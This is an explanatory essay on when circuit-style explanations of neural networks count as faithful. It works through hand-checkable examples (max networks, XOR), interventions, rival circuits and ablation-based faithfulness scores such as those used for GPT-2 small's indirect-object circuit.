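# When a circuit-style explanation of a neural network counts as faithful, and how it reduces to pieces that can be checked by hand

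## Circuits, and the idea of explaining a network by substitution

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's overall structure and write a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the program does well on its training examples. Because no one sets the weights by hand, a finished network comes with no explanation of how it turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one by examining the computation inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this approach with behavioural study, which collects pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the network as a black box.

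Many of the field's explanations work by substitution. A researcher picks out part of a network and claims that it performs an operation people already understand, such as taking a maximum or detecting a curve. If the claim is right, one could replace the part with that operation and lose nothing that matters.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the network's input.

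A common choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(t) = max(t, 0)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a function like this, extra neurons would add little, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With it, a neuron can output zero over one range of inputs and a positive number over another, and networks combine many such neurons to compute more complicated functions.

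Neurons sit in layers, each of which reads the one before it, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A plain network with two hidden layers computes

W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the list of inputs, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases, and ReLU acts on every number separately. That formula is the entire network. Any explanation in terms of maxima or curves has to be an explanation of it.

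Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Its components read from this stream and add their results back into it. An attention head moves information between positions. For every position it computes a query, a key and a value, each a set of weighted sums of the stream there. It scores the current position's query against the keys of the current and earlier positions, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another set of weights, and adds the result to the stream. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at that position and σ is a nonlinear function, ReLU in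 the original transformer.

Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream, so the final stream equals the initial representation of the tokens plus the sum of those outputs. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. Their formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose size depends on the input, which they justify as an approximation.

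### Features, superposition and circuits

Explanations of a network rarely refer to individual weights and neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed features as the fundamental unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. They claimed that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, or sometimes a single neuron. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, where early layers contain detectors for edges and curves and later ones contain detectors for wheels or floppy ears. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activation both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. They treat the claim about directions as a hypothesis that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

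Many neurons carry more than one feature. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no visual property shared by all three. They call such neurons polysemantic and point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

Their proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. They traced one case in InceptionV1. A middle layer has a clean car detector, which looks for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no clean car detector and instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. This can work because a space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially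 many nearly perpendicular ones. Cars and dogs also seldom appear in the same place, which lets later layers separate them again. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Either way, a part named in an explanation may have no neuron of its own in the network.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation to which researchers attribute a particular behaviour. In *Zoom In*, the nodes are features and the edges are the weights between them. One of its circuits recognises dog heads using two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways suppress each other over several layers, then merge into a detector that works for both directions. In work on transformers, the nodes can also be whole attention heads or MLPs.

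### Filan's proposal

A diagram of features and weights is not yet an explanation that a programmer could read. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed a stricter goal in a blog post, "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning" (announced in CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 10 June 2018). He later added that conversations with Chris Olah had probably influenced it.

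Filan wanted tools that take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode (program text for human readers) that developers could understand without running the system. The pseudocode may use high-level operations, or primitives, such as "sort", "argmax" (find which item is largest) or "detect cats". Each primitive must itself reduce to similar pseudocode, and so on. The process ideally ends at a part of the original network small enough that a person could "understand its functional behaviour with pen and paper within an hour".

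He required the pseudocode to be faithful, meaning that repeatedly replacing each primitive with its own pseudocode, down to the lowest level, should produce the original network, or one so close to it that the differences are irrelevant. By this standard, we can test an explanation by carrying out the substitutions and comparing the result with the original network.

Filan also required primitives that people can understand. Without this requirement, a 256-layer image classifier could pass the first test if it were described as f₂(f₁(input)), where f₁ is the first 128 layers and f₂ is the rest. That description is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Filan wanted edge detectors that feed into detectors of ears and textures, which then combine into a judgement about the picture. He also hoped the primitives would be independent enough to reuse wherever the same function occurs.

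The post allows that the tools might slightly modify the network to make it easier to analyse, provided that the modified version performs about as well. Where the assembled network differs from the original, Filan suggested that developers should presumably deploy the assembled one, "just in case". The choice matters because the pseudocode describes the assembled network exactly. If developers deploy that network, the explanation has no error, and the remaining question is whether the network does its job. Somebody has to show that the differences are irrelevant if they deploy the original instead.

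Filan expected that some primitives would be hard to break down further. For example, a program that plays Tetris might reduce to a strategy and a step that locates the falling piece, but explaining that step would require other tools, such as visualisations of what its neurons respond to. Commenters doubted that the pseudocode of a very capable system would be readable.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, come close to carrying out the proposal on a small scale. They trained small transformers on single tasks and translated them into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but it is far too long to read. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it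 has 16,201,616 lines. They then removed whatever made little difference to the predictions and, where they could, replaced learned tables of numbers with primitives from a library. The resulting program has three lines, which count the characters and favour the most common one. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

Their program for sorting is close to Filan's own example. The attention step gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and a second step sharpens that weighting into a single choice. The program therefore sorts by repeatedly finding the next larger number. However, the sharpening step did not reduce to a library primitive, and the researchers interpreted it by looking at what it did to twelve sample inputs.

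Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful when it makes the same predictions as the model, at every scored position, on at least 90% of inputs. This standard is much looser than recovering the original network. They found faithful programs for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, on all eight algorithmic tasks where such models emerged and on 9 of 14 formal languages. The method failed on models that did not work on longer inputs. They attribute this to the models, which probably contain no short program, but acknowledge that the method can miss one that exists. They did not test the method on large language models.

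*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) attempts this kind of substitution, with a more modest aim. It describes fewer than 1,000 Python programs, written by a language model, that imitate the attention patterns of heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. When programs replaced a quarter of the heads, average perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) rose by 16% in the best case. The programs are readable and the models keep working, but a 16% rise is hard to call irrelevant in Filan's sense.

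Substitution can also work perfectly, as it did for a network that OpenAI's Astra model wrote, weight by weight, to play the video game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two agents independently translated the network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had set only 4% of the weights, but made many of them large, so the network's decision units always switched fully on or off. In a comparable trained network, training had set nearly all the weights, and their median size was 0.08. The translators were probably recovering a program that existed before the weights did, and there is no guarantee that a trained network has such a program to recover.

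### Small pieces as mathematics

Filan started from the whole program and worked down, whereas Olah and colleagues started from individual neurons and worked up. They argued that it is hard to say anything reliably true about the behaviour of a whole network. A claim about a circuit is easier to refute, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. If the circuit is small enough, they argued, one can check statements about its behaviour mathematically, by writing down the weights and working out what follows.

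They conceded that such statements are much smaller in scope than statements about the model's behaviour, but thought that with enough effort the large statements might break down into small ones. They presented this as a hope. Even for the curve detectors, their best-studied case, there were many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

The maximum of two numbers shows what a question of this kind looks like at its easiest:

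max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

If b is larger, the right-hand side is a + (b − a), which is b. Otherwise the ReLU is zero and the right-hand side is a. The identity holds exactly for every pair of real numbers, including equal ones, and checking it takes far less than Filan's hour.

Building this in a layered network requires passing the value of a through a layer of ReLUs unchanged. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives the standard identity for this, a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). So three neurons in one hidden layer are enough, and they compute ReLU(a), ReLU(−a) and ReLU(b − a).

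Suppose a network reads four numbers and returns the largest. A program for this task can compare the numbers in two pairs and then compare the larger number from each pair, which we call the tree. It can also go through the numbers in order, keeping the largest so far, which we call the chain. The table shows both, with an example and the resources needed to wire them up in the plain way just described.

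| | Tree | Chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | max(max(a, b), max(c, d)) | max(max(max(a, b), c), d) |
| Intermediate maxima for 3, 7, 5, 2 | 7 and 5 | 7 and 7 |
| Output | 7 | 7 |
| Hidden layers | 2 | 3 |
| Neurons | 9 | 15 |

The two programs always give the same output, because the largest number wins every comparison it enters. As an intermediate step, the tree computes max(c, d), which is 5 in the example, while the chain instead computes max(a, b, c). It is therefore impossible to determine which of the two programs a network runs from its inputs and outputs alone, however many are collected.

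There are other candidates. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) gives a different formula for the bottom step, max(a, b) = (ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b)/2, which treats both numbers alike. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, used a computer search to find networks that compute the maximum of five, six, seven and eight numbers with only two hidden layers, where a tree needs three. Myrisiotis built one for six numbers, with 17 neurons in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second. In the second layer, 33 of the neurons compare one sum of two pairwise maxima with another such sum, and the output is correct because most of the terms cancel. Given the inputs a, b, c, d, d, d, this network returns the largest of four numbers, with the same number of hidden layers as the tree for four numbers. The tree would predict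 all of these outputs correctly but describe very little of what the 41 neurons do.

The same network, which has 58 hidden neurons, gives some idea of how quickly the proofs get harder. A computer search found the identity behind it. The proof that the identity holds for all real inputs can be followed by hand, but it needs two lemmas and an analysis by cases. For seven numbers, Myrisiotis knows of no short proof that can be checked by hand.

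Suppose a researcher examines a trained four-number network and reports that it runs the tree. This explanation is faithful if the network really reaches its answers through max(a, b) and max(c, d). Trained weights will not be exactly 1 and −1, so the match will be imperfect. How close must it be for the explanation to count as faithful? And should the reduction stop at "max", at ReLU(b − a), or at the individual weights?

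## Agreement in outputs, under intervention and in mechanism

Researchers who call an explanation faithful may mean that it gives the same outputs as the network, that it also predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internals, or that its intermediate steps are the ones the network uses. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and an explanation can get every output right while describing the wrong computation.

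### Three claims

Take a network N, an explanation E of it, and a set D of inputs. Behavioural agreement on D means that

E(x) = N(x) for every x in D.

A claim of behavioural agreement includes the set of inputs it covers. If an explanation matches a network on four inputs, we don't know whether it matches on any others until someone checks. Researchers also often accept less than exact agreement, as Huang and colleagues did with their 90% threshold.

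An intervention sets a value inside the network by hand and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. To make the same change in the explanation, we need an alignment map, which links each of the explanation's variables to its location in the network. E and N agree under a stated set of interventions if, for every input in D, each change to E and the matching change to N lead to the same output. Changing nothing counts as one of the interventions, so agreement under intervention includes behavioural agreement. The theory of causal abstraction makes such comparisons precise.

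Mechanistic faithfulness is the claim that the steps of E correspond to steps in N. At each step of E, the matching place in N holds the right value, N computes that value from the same earlier values as E does, and N then uses it in the same way. Interventions give good evidence for this, but a researcher can try only some of them, and a wrong account of the mechanism can still predict the results of those correctly.

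None of the three claims depends on whether a human reader finds the explanation convincing. The tree is an appealing account of how a network might find the largest of four numbers because it works like the semi-finals and final of a tournament, but its appeal is not evidence that a particular network works that way. Few people would guess the mechanism of Myrisiotis's network for six numbers, in which most of the terms cancel at the end. Similarly, language models can write out their reasoning, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work in which the written reasoning did not reliably describe the process behind the answer.

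### A lookup table

Suppose the four-number network only receives whole numbers from 0 to 9. There are 10,000 possible inputs, so we can run the network on all of them and write the answers in a table. The table has perfect behavioural agreement on this set. It has no entry for the input 3, 7, 5, 12, whereas a network that compares numbers would return 12.

The table also goes from input to output in one step, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if we altered the value the network had computed for max(a, b). It is usually wrong as an account of the mechanism too, because the network computes intermediate values and the table has none.

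Sometimes the lookup table is the faithful explanation. One could build a network that memorises its 10,000 inputs, with a separate neuron for each in its last hidden layer. Each neuron would switch on only for its own input and contribute the stored answer. The tree would then be unfaithful because the network works as a lookup table, even though the tree is much shorter and most people would prefer it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for such cases, noting that trained networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, so a true account of a network need not be interesting.

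### The tree and the chain under intervention

Suppose a researcher claims that a network runs the tree, max(max(a, b), max(c, d)), when it actually runs the chain, max(max(max(a, b), c), d). The researcher can distinguish the two by intervening, but only with the right interventions.

Changing the value of max(a, b) does not distinguish the two programs. Both compute it, and if we replace it with some number u, both return the largest of u, c and d. A researcher who tested only this step would see the tree pass every time.

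The programs differ in what they compute next. Suppose the researcher mistakes the place that holds the chain's max(a, b, c) for one that holds the tree's max(c, d), and tests the claim with an interchange intervention. This means running the network on 3, 7, 5, 2 but setting that place to the value it takes on another input. Here are two choices for the other input:

| Other input | Value copied in | Output according to the tree | Output of the network |
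| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 9, 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The 9 is larger than every other value, so both programs return it. When we copy in the 4, the tree still has the 7 from max(a, b), so it returns 7. In the chain, the 4 has overwritten the 7, so the last step compares 4 with 2 and returns 4. One intervention like this is enough to refute the claim under the researcher's alignment map, but interventions like the one with the 9 can't refute it, however many we run.

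The same problem comes up one level down. We have seen two formulas for max(a, b):

a + ReLU(b − a)

(ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b)/2

For a = 3 and b = 7, the neuron that computes ReLU(b − a) has the value 4 under both formulas, and both return 7. Now set that neuron to 6. The shorter formula gives 3 + 6 = 9, and the symmetric one gives (0 + 6 + 10)/2 = 8. So two networks can match in every output, in the value of this neuron, and under every intervention on the pairwise maxima, and still use the neuron differently. If a network runs the tree with the symmetric formula, an explanation that says it runs the tree by computing a + ReLU(b − a) is right about the tree but wrong about the formula. Anyone who claims mechanistic faithfulness therefore has to say at what level of detail.

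### Agreement on every possible input

Two programs can agree on every possible input and still use different mechanisms, as the tree and the chain do. A lookup table that listed the output for every input would also match them both. If each of the four numbers takes up 32 bits, that table would need 2¹²⁸ entries, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A network's outputs show which function it computes, but many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, we can add two identical neurons to any hidden layer and connect them to a neuron in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel on every input, so adding them doesn't change the outputs. But setting one of the two neurons by hand can change the outputs, and this intervention was not possible in the original network.

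Complete agreement would still be valuable to somebody who only wants to know what the unmodified network will output, since they could rely on the table, the tree or the chain. For a large network, though, researchers have agreement on a sample of inputs at best, and mechanism matters partly because it supports predictions beyond the sample. If a network really compares its inputs, we have some reason to expect correct answers for numbers that nobody has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a purely behavioural explanation of a network with a very large input space has to leave out some inputs or lump them together, and they expect both kinds of explanation to do badly on unfamiliar inputs. Mechanism also matters to anyone who plans to edit the network, since an edit is an intervention.

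### Explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic faithfulness "explanatory faithfulness". They define an explanation as faithful over a given distribution of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. They add that the stages of the explanation should have locations in the network, and that matching outputs are not enough if the algorithms differ.

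The definition is based on the idea that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour. A network that does well on new data must have picked up some of the regularities in its training data, and these show up as structure inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure the ur-explanation, and a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches it. They argue that without such a target, claims that a circuit is equivalent to a network could only be about statistics of behaviour.

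Even when a network is built to run the tree, we can apply the definition only once we have said how to read the network's activations. In the wiring described earlier, no neuron in the first hidden layer computes max(a, b). On the input 3, 7, 5, 2, the three neurons that deal with a and b hold 3, 0 and 4, and the explanation's 7 exists only as the weighted sum 3 − 0 + 4 that feeds the next layer. An alignment map specifies how to read the activations, which the definition leaves implicit.

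The definition also does not by itself require each value to depend on the earlier ones in the right way. If we added a column for every neuron to the lookup table, it would match every activation on every listed input. But it would fail under intervention, because changing an entry in one column leaves the other columns unchanged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out such a table elsewhere in the paper by requiring the explanation's causal structure to match the network's at each stage.

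They also discuss the full trace of the network's arithmetic on an input, which is similar to this table but more defensible as an explanation. The trace is accurate at every step and proves what the network outputs for that input. They still consider it a poor explanation in most cases because it is neither short nor illuminating. Filan's description of an image classifier as two blocks of 128 layers has the same weakness.

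An explanation of this kind also treats activations as representing things, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions for representation from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property in question. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Copying in activations from another input must also be able to make the network misrepresent the property. For example, if the network is given 3, 7, 5, 2 and we copy in activations that represent max(c, d) as 9, it should answer 9.

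Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a well-defined ur-explanation to match by adapting the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. The original argument is that scientific theories make many accurate predictions about new phenomena, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So our best theories are probably close to true, and the things they describe, such as electrons, probably exist.

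They apply the argument to the network first. Trained networks also predict new data very well, which would be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world, so there are real representations to find. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass Harding's conditions, it could have the mechanism wrong only by a remarkable coincidence. They conclude that such an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation, which they hold to be unique.

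The step about the researcher's explanation is fairly convincing, because predicting activations layer by layer is a demanding test. Someone who explained a tree network by the chain would fail it as soon as they looked for max(a, b, c) and didn't find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example that may pass, which is Nanda and colleagues' (2023) account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock). They concede that some other explanations match the layers less well, and noticeably change the model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of the model.

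It is much less clear that the ur-explanation is unique. A network's success is a reason to think that it has picked up some real structure, but not that only one description of that structure is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept Dmitry Vaintrob's principle that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must choose how to measure precision. The right choices depend on what the explanation is for. A guarantee about a safety-critical system, for example, may need more precision than rough steering does. "Closely match" has no fixed meaning until somebody makes these choices, so any uniqueness would be relative to them, and two people with different purposes may end up with different best explanations.

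### Rival explanations in tiny networks

We can check whether several explanations fit a small enough network by listing every candidate. Researchers have done this for very small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. The candidate explanations were arrangements of logic gates such as "and" and "or".

The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a part of the network that reproduced the behaviour and then interpreted it. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for activations that carried it out, using interventions to test the match. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. With the first, they found more than one circuit that reproduced the behaviour, and more than one interpretation of a single circuit. With the second, they found more than one algorithm that matched the network under the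 interventions, and the same algorithm could match in more than one place.

A network built by hand shows how this can happen. The function XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Take a network with a single hidden layer of four ReLU neurons, and let its output be the sum of two halves:

difference half: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

counting half: ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

The network answers 1 if the sum is greater than ½, and 0 otherwise. We can apply the same rule to each half separately.

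| Input (x, y) | Difference half | Counting half | Whole network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On the four Boolean inputs, each half gives the right answer by itself, and the halves share no hidden neurons. So two separate circuits both agree perfectly with the network's answers on these inputs. Other inputs do not settle which is better, because only the counting half matches the whole network at (½, ½), and only the difference half does at (0, 2).

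Interventions are a better test here. If we set ReLU(y − x) to zero on the input (0, 1), the difference half gives 0, but the whole network still outputs 1 because the counting half is intact. Setting ReLU(x + y) to zero shows the same problem with the counting half. The network computes the answer in two ways, so neither half alone fully explains how it works.

Other rival explanations are less troubling. On Boolean inputs, ReLU(x − y) is 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0. If we read 1 as "true", this neuron computes "x and not y", and the difference half returns 1 when either of its neurons is true. If we instead read 0 as "true" for the hidden neurons, the same neuron computes "y or not x", and the difference half returns 1 unless both of its neurons are true. The two descriptions use different logic gates but agree on every activation and on every intervention that sets a neuron to 0 or 1.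 It is hard to see what further fact could make one right and the other wrong, so counting such pairs as two surviving explanations makes the ambiguity look worse than it is.

The forum series "Which Circuit is it?", written by the forum user unruly abstractions with a group called Groundless, describes a similar search. Its networks have two inputs and two hidden layers of two to four neurons each, and they learn XOR and other simple logic functions. The main example learns XOR with two neurons in each hidden layer. It has ten connections, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which to keep. With three neurons in each hidden layer, it would have 18 connections and 262,144 ways.

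Several sets of neurons gave circuits with perfect accuracy on the four Boolean inputs, and many of these circuits were not contained in one another. Even with the neurons fixed, more than one set of connections worked. Preferring the smallest circuit did not always single out one circuit, because two circuits could have the same number of connections in different places.

Testing more inputs did not show which of the two leading circuits, numbers 34 and 44, was better. Both followed the full network fairly well on noisy inputs and on distant ones such as (0, 10). This network had been trained on inputs with random noise (a standard deviation of 0.2). In a network trained with almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the kind of input. Number 44 did better than number 47 on noisy inputs but worse on distant ones. Some circuits even outperformed the full network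 under noise, which is odd for explanations of that network.

*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the third part of the series, compares interventions on neurons inside and outside each circuit, using values within the neurons' usual range and far beyond it.

| | Usual values | Extreme values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons inside the circuit | Number 34 follows the full network slightly better than number 44 | Most circuits pass |
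| Neurons outside the circuit | Both circuits pass | Every circuit fails |

Number 34 had the better average over the four tests, but the gap was too small to call it the right circuit. The high pass rate for extreme values inside the circuit probably has little to do with faithfulness. These neurons use tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1 and barely changes once inputs are large, so very different circuits can agree.

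The series takes the failures in the last cell as a sign that the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network leaks. That is fair, but almost no circuit could pass this test. If a neuron outside the circuit has any nonzero weight to the output, we can flip the answer by setting the neuron to a large enough value, even one that tanh could never produce. The failures matter for hardware faults or large edits, but they are only weak evidence about how the network computes XOR on ordinary inputs. The next part, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, looks for a clearer answer using counterfactual comparisons that treat the whole circuit as a single component.

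These experiments show that several explanations can pass the usual tests, even when researchers can check every candidate. I would not use them to estimate how many competing explanations to expect in a large model. A Boolean function of two inputs has only four input combinations, so a wrong circuit can easily get them all right. A language task rules out far more candidates, but a large network also contains far more of them.

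### Adding criteria, or accepting several explanations

One response is to add criteria so that fewer explanations pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns several criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. Circuits built into a model by design met the criteria well, but circuits discovered in trained models did not strictly meet them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see such tests as a practical way to apply their own standard, but suspect that current significance levels are much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

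Adding criteria helps only if they agree. When one circuit does better under noise and another does better on distant inputs, someone has to decide how much each test counts, and a plain average is hard to justify. Breaking ties by simplicity is also risky, because it would lead us to choose the tree if we had only the outputs of the network that memorised 10,000 answers.

The other response is to accept several explanations. People who want to predict a network's outputs or control its behaviour may not need their explanation to be unique, as long as it works, but people who want to understand the network have more reason to want a unique one. Accepting several seems right when they agree under every intervention the user might make, as the two readings of the logic gates do. It is much riskier when the only evidence is that the outputs match. For example, somebody who wants to stop the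 hand-built network from computing XOR might accept the difference half as a good enough explanation and delete its two neurons, but the network would still give the right answer on all four Boolean inputs.

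## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the network

In the hand-built XOR network, the difference half still gives the right answers after the other half is deleted. Most tests of circuits in language models work the same way. Researchers keep the proposed circuit, disable the rest of the network and check how much of the behaviour survives. They usually call the result a faithfulness score, although it measures how closely the damaged network's behaviour matches the intact network's.

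### The procedure

The test needs a task, which is a set of prompts that require the same kind of answer, and a metric that scores the network's output on each prompt. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. A common metric is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of a particular wrong answer.

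The researchers run the network on each prompt but ablate everything outside the circuit, which means overwriting those activations with other values. The components in the circuit compute as usual from whatever reaches them. The last step is to compare the average metric m with that of the full model:

score = (m(circuit) − m(baseline)) / (m(full model) − m(baseline))

The baseline is the network with everything ablated, including the circuit. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 3.25 and the baseline 1, the score is (3.25 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 75%. Dividing 3.25 by 4 would give 81%, but that credits the circuit with the logit difference of 1 that the network produces without it. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) apply this formula to pairs of prompts. For "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, the baseline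 is the model's output on "The books on the table".

There are three common choices for the values that go in:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation copies the activation from another input, so it is an interchange intervention on everything outside the circuit.

Zero ablation removes all the information in an activation, including constants that later components may rely on. The other two remove only what varies across the inputs.

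The choice matters even in a tiny network. Suppose a network finds the largest of four numbers by computing max(a, b) and max(c, d) and then comparing the results. A researcher proposes a circuit that includes max(a, b) and the final comparison but leaves out max(c, d). Each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the metric is the share of the 10,000 possible inputs that get a correct answer. For the baseline, we ablate both pairwise maxima.

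| Ablation | Value in place of max(c, d) | Circuit correct | Baseline correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 56.7% | 0.01% | 57% |
| Mean | 6.15 | 42.4% | 0% | 42% |
| Resample | max(c, d) from a random input | 48.6% | 22.6% | 34% |

Every row tests the same circuit. Zero ablation makes the circuit look better than it is because 0 is the smallest possible input, so it is never larger than a or b. The mean is larger than both whenever a and b are 6 or less, and the network then returns 6.15, which is never correct. Resampling gives higher raw accuracy than the mean but a lower normalised score, because an answer copied from another input is right by chance 22.6% of the time.

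Researchers also have to choose between ablating nodes and ablating edges. Node ablation replaces a component's output everywhere it is used. Edge ablation replaces it only in the input to one later component, while the others still receive the true value. In the formula a + ReLU(b − a), for example, a is both added directly and used inside the ReLU. If a is 3 and b is 7, zeroing a as a node gives 0 + ReLU(7 − 0) = 7, but zeroing it only inside the ReLU gives 3 + ReLU(7 − 0) = 10. In a transformer, researchers ablate an edge by changing one term of the residual stream sum for just one later component.

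### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of the test is on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, Mary. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

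A simple algorithm for the task is to find all the names, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 heads carries out this algorithm. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to make later heads attend less to John. Name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. A fourth major class unexpectedly makes the correct name less likely, and three minor classes do related jobs.

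"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit of 26 attention heads by replacing the output of every other head with that head's average output (mean ablation). The averages came from prompts with three unrelated names, such as a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and a third person gives the drink. Averages over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to work out by itself. The test left every MLP in place. When all the MLPs after the first layer were knocked out, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are only part of what it needs.

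The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, which was 3.56. This is a 13% shortfall, so Wang and colleagues, who did not subtract a baseline, reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues did not think this score was enough, because either of two parallel mechanisms, like the halves of the XOR network, will score well alone. They therefore added a criterion called completeness. Write F(C) for the average logit difference of the circuit C, F(M) for that of the full model M, and C \ K for the circuit without a set of components K. The circuit is complete if

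|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every K inside C. In other words, the circuit and the model should react in the same way to the same damage. The difference half of the XOR network fails when K is the difference half itself, since the circuit then has nothing left and the network still gives every answer correctly.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

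Testing every K was not feasible, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. A search that built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible reached a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the strict form of the criterion. The sets that produced large gaps mostly mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

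Minimality requires that a circuit have no useless parts. Wang and colleagues count a component as useful if removing it makes a large difference after some other set of components, K, has been removed. Without first removing K, each half of the XOR network would look useless because the other half compensates for its removal. Every head in their circuit passed with a suitable K, though for some heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

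A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, compared with 0.46 for the main circuit. It therefore did better on the usual score, even though it left more out. But it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because knocking out whole classes of heads or random sets of heads was enough.

### The same circuit under other ablations

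Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that go into an ablation test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They also rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

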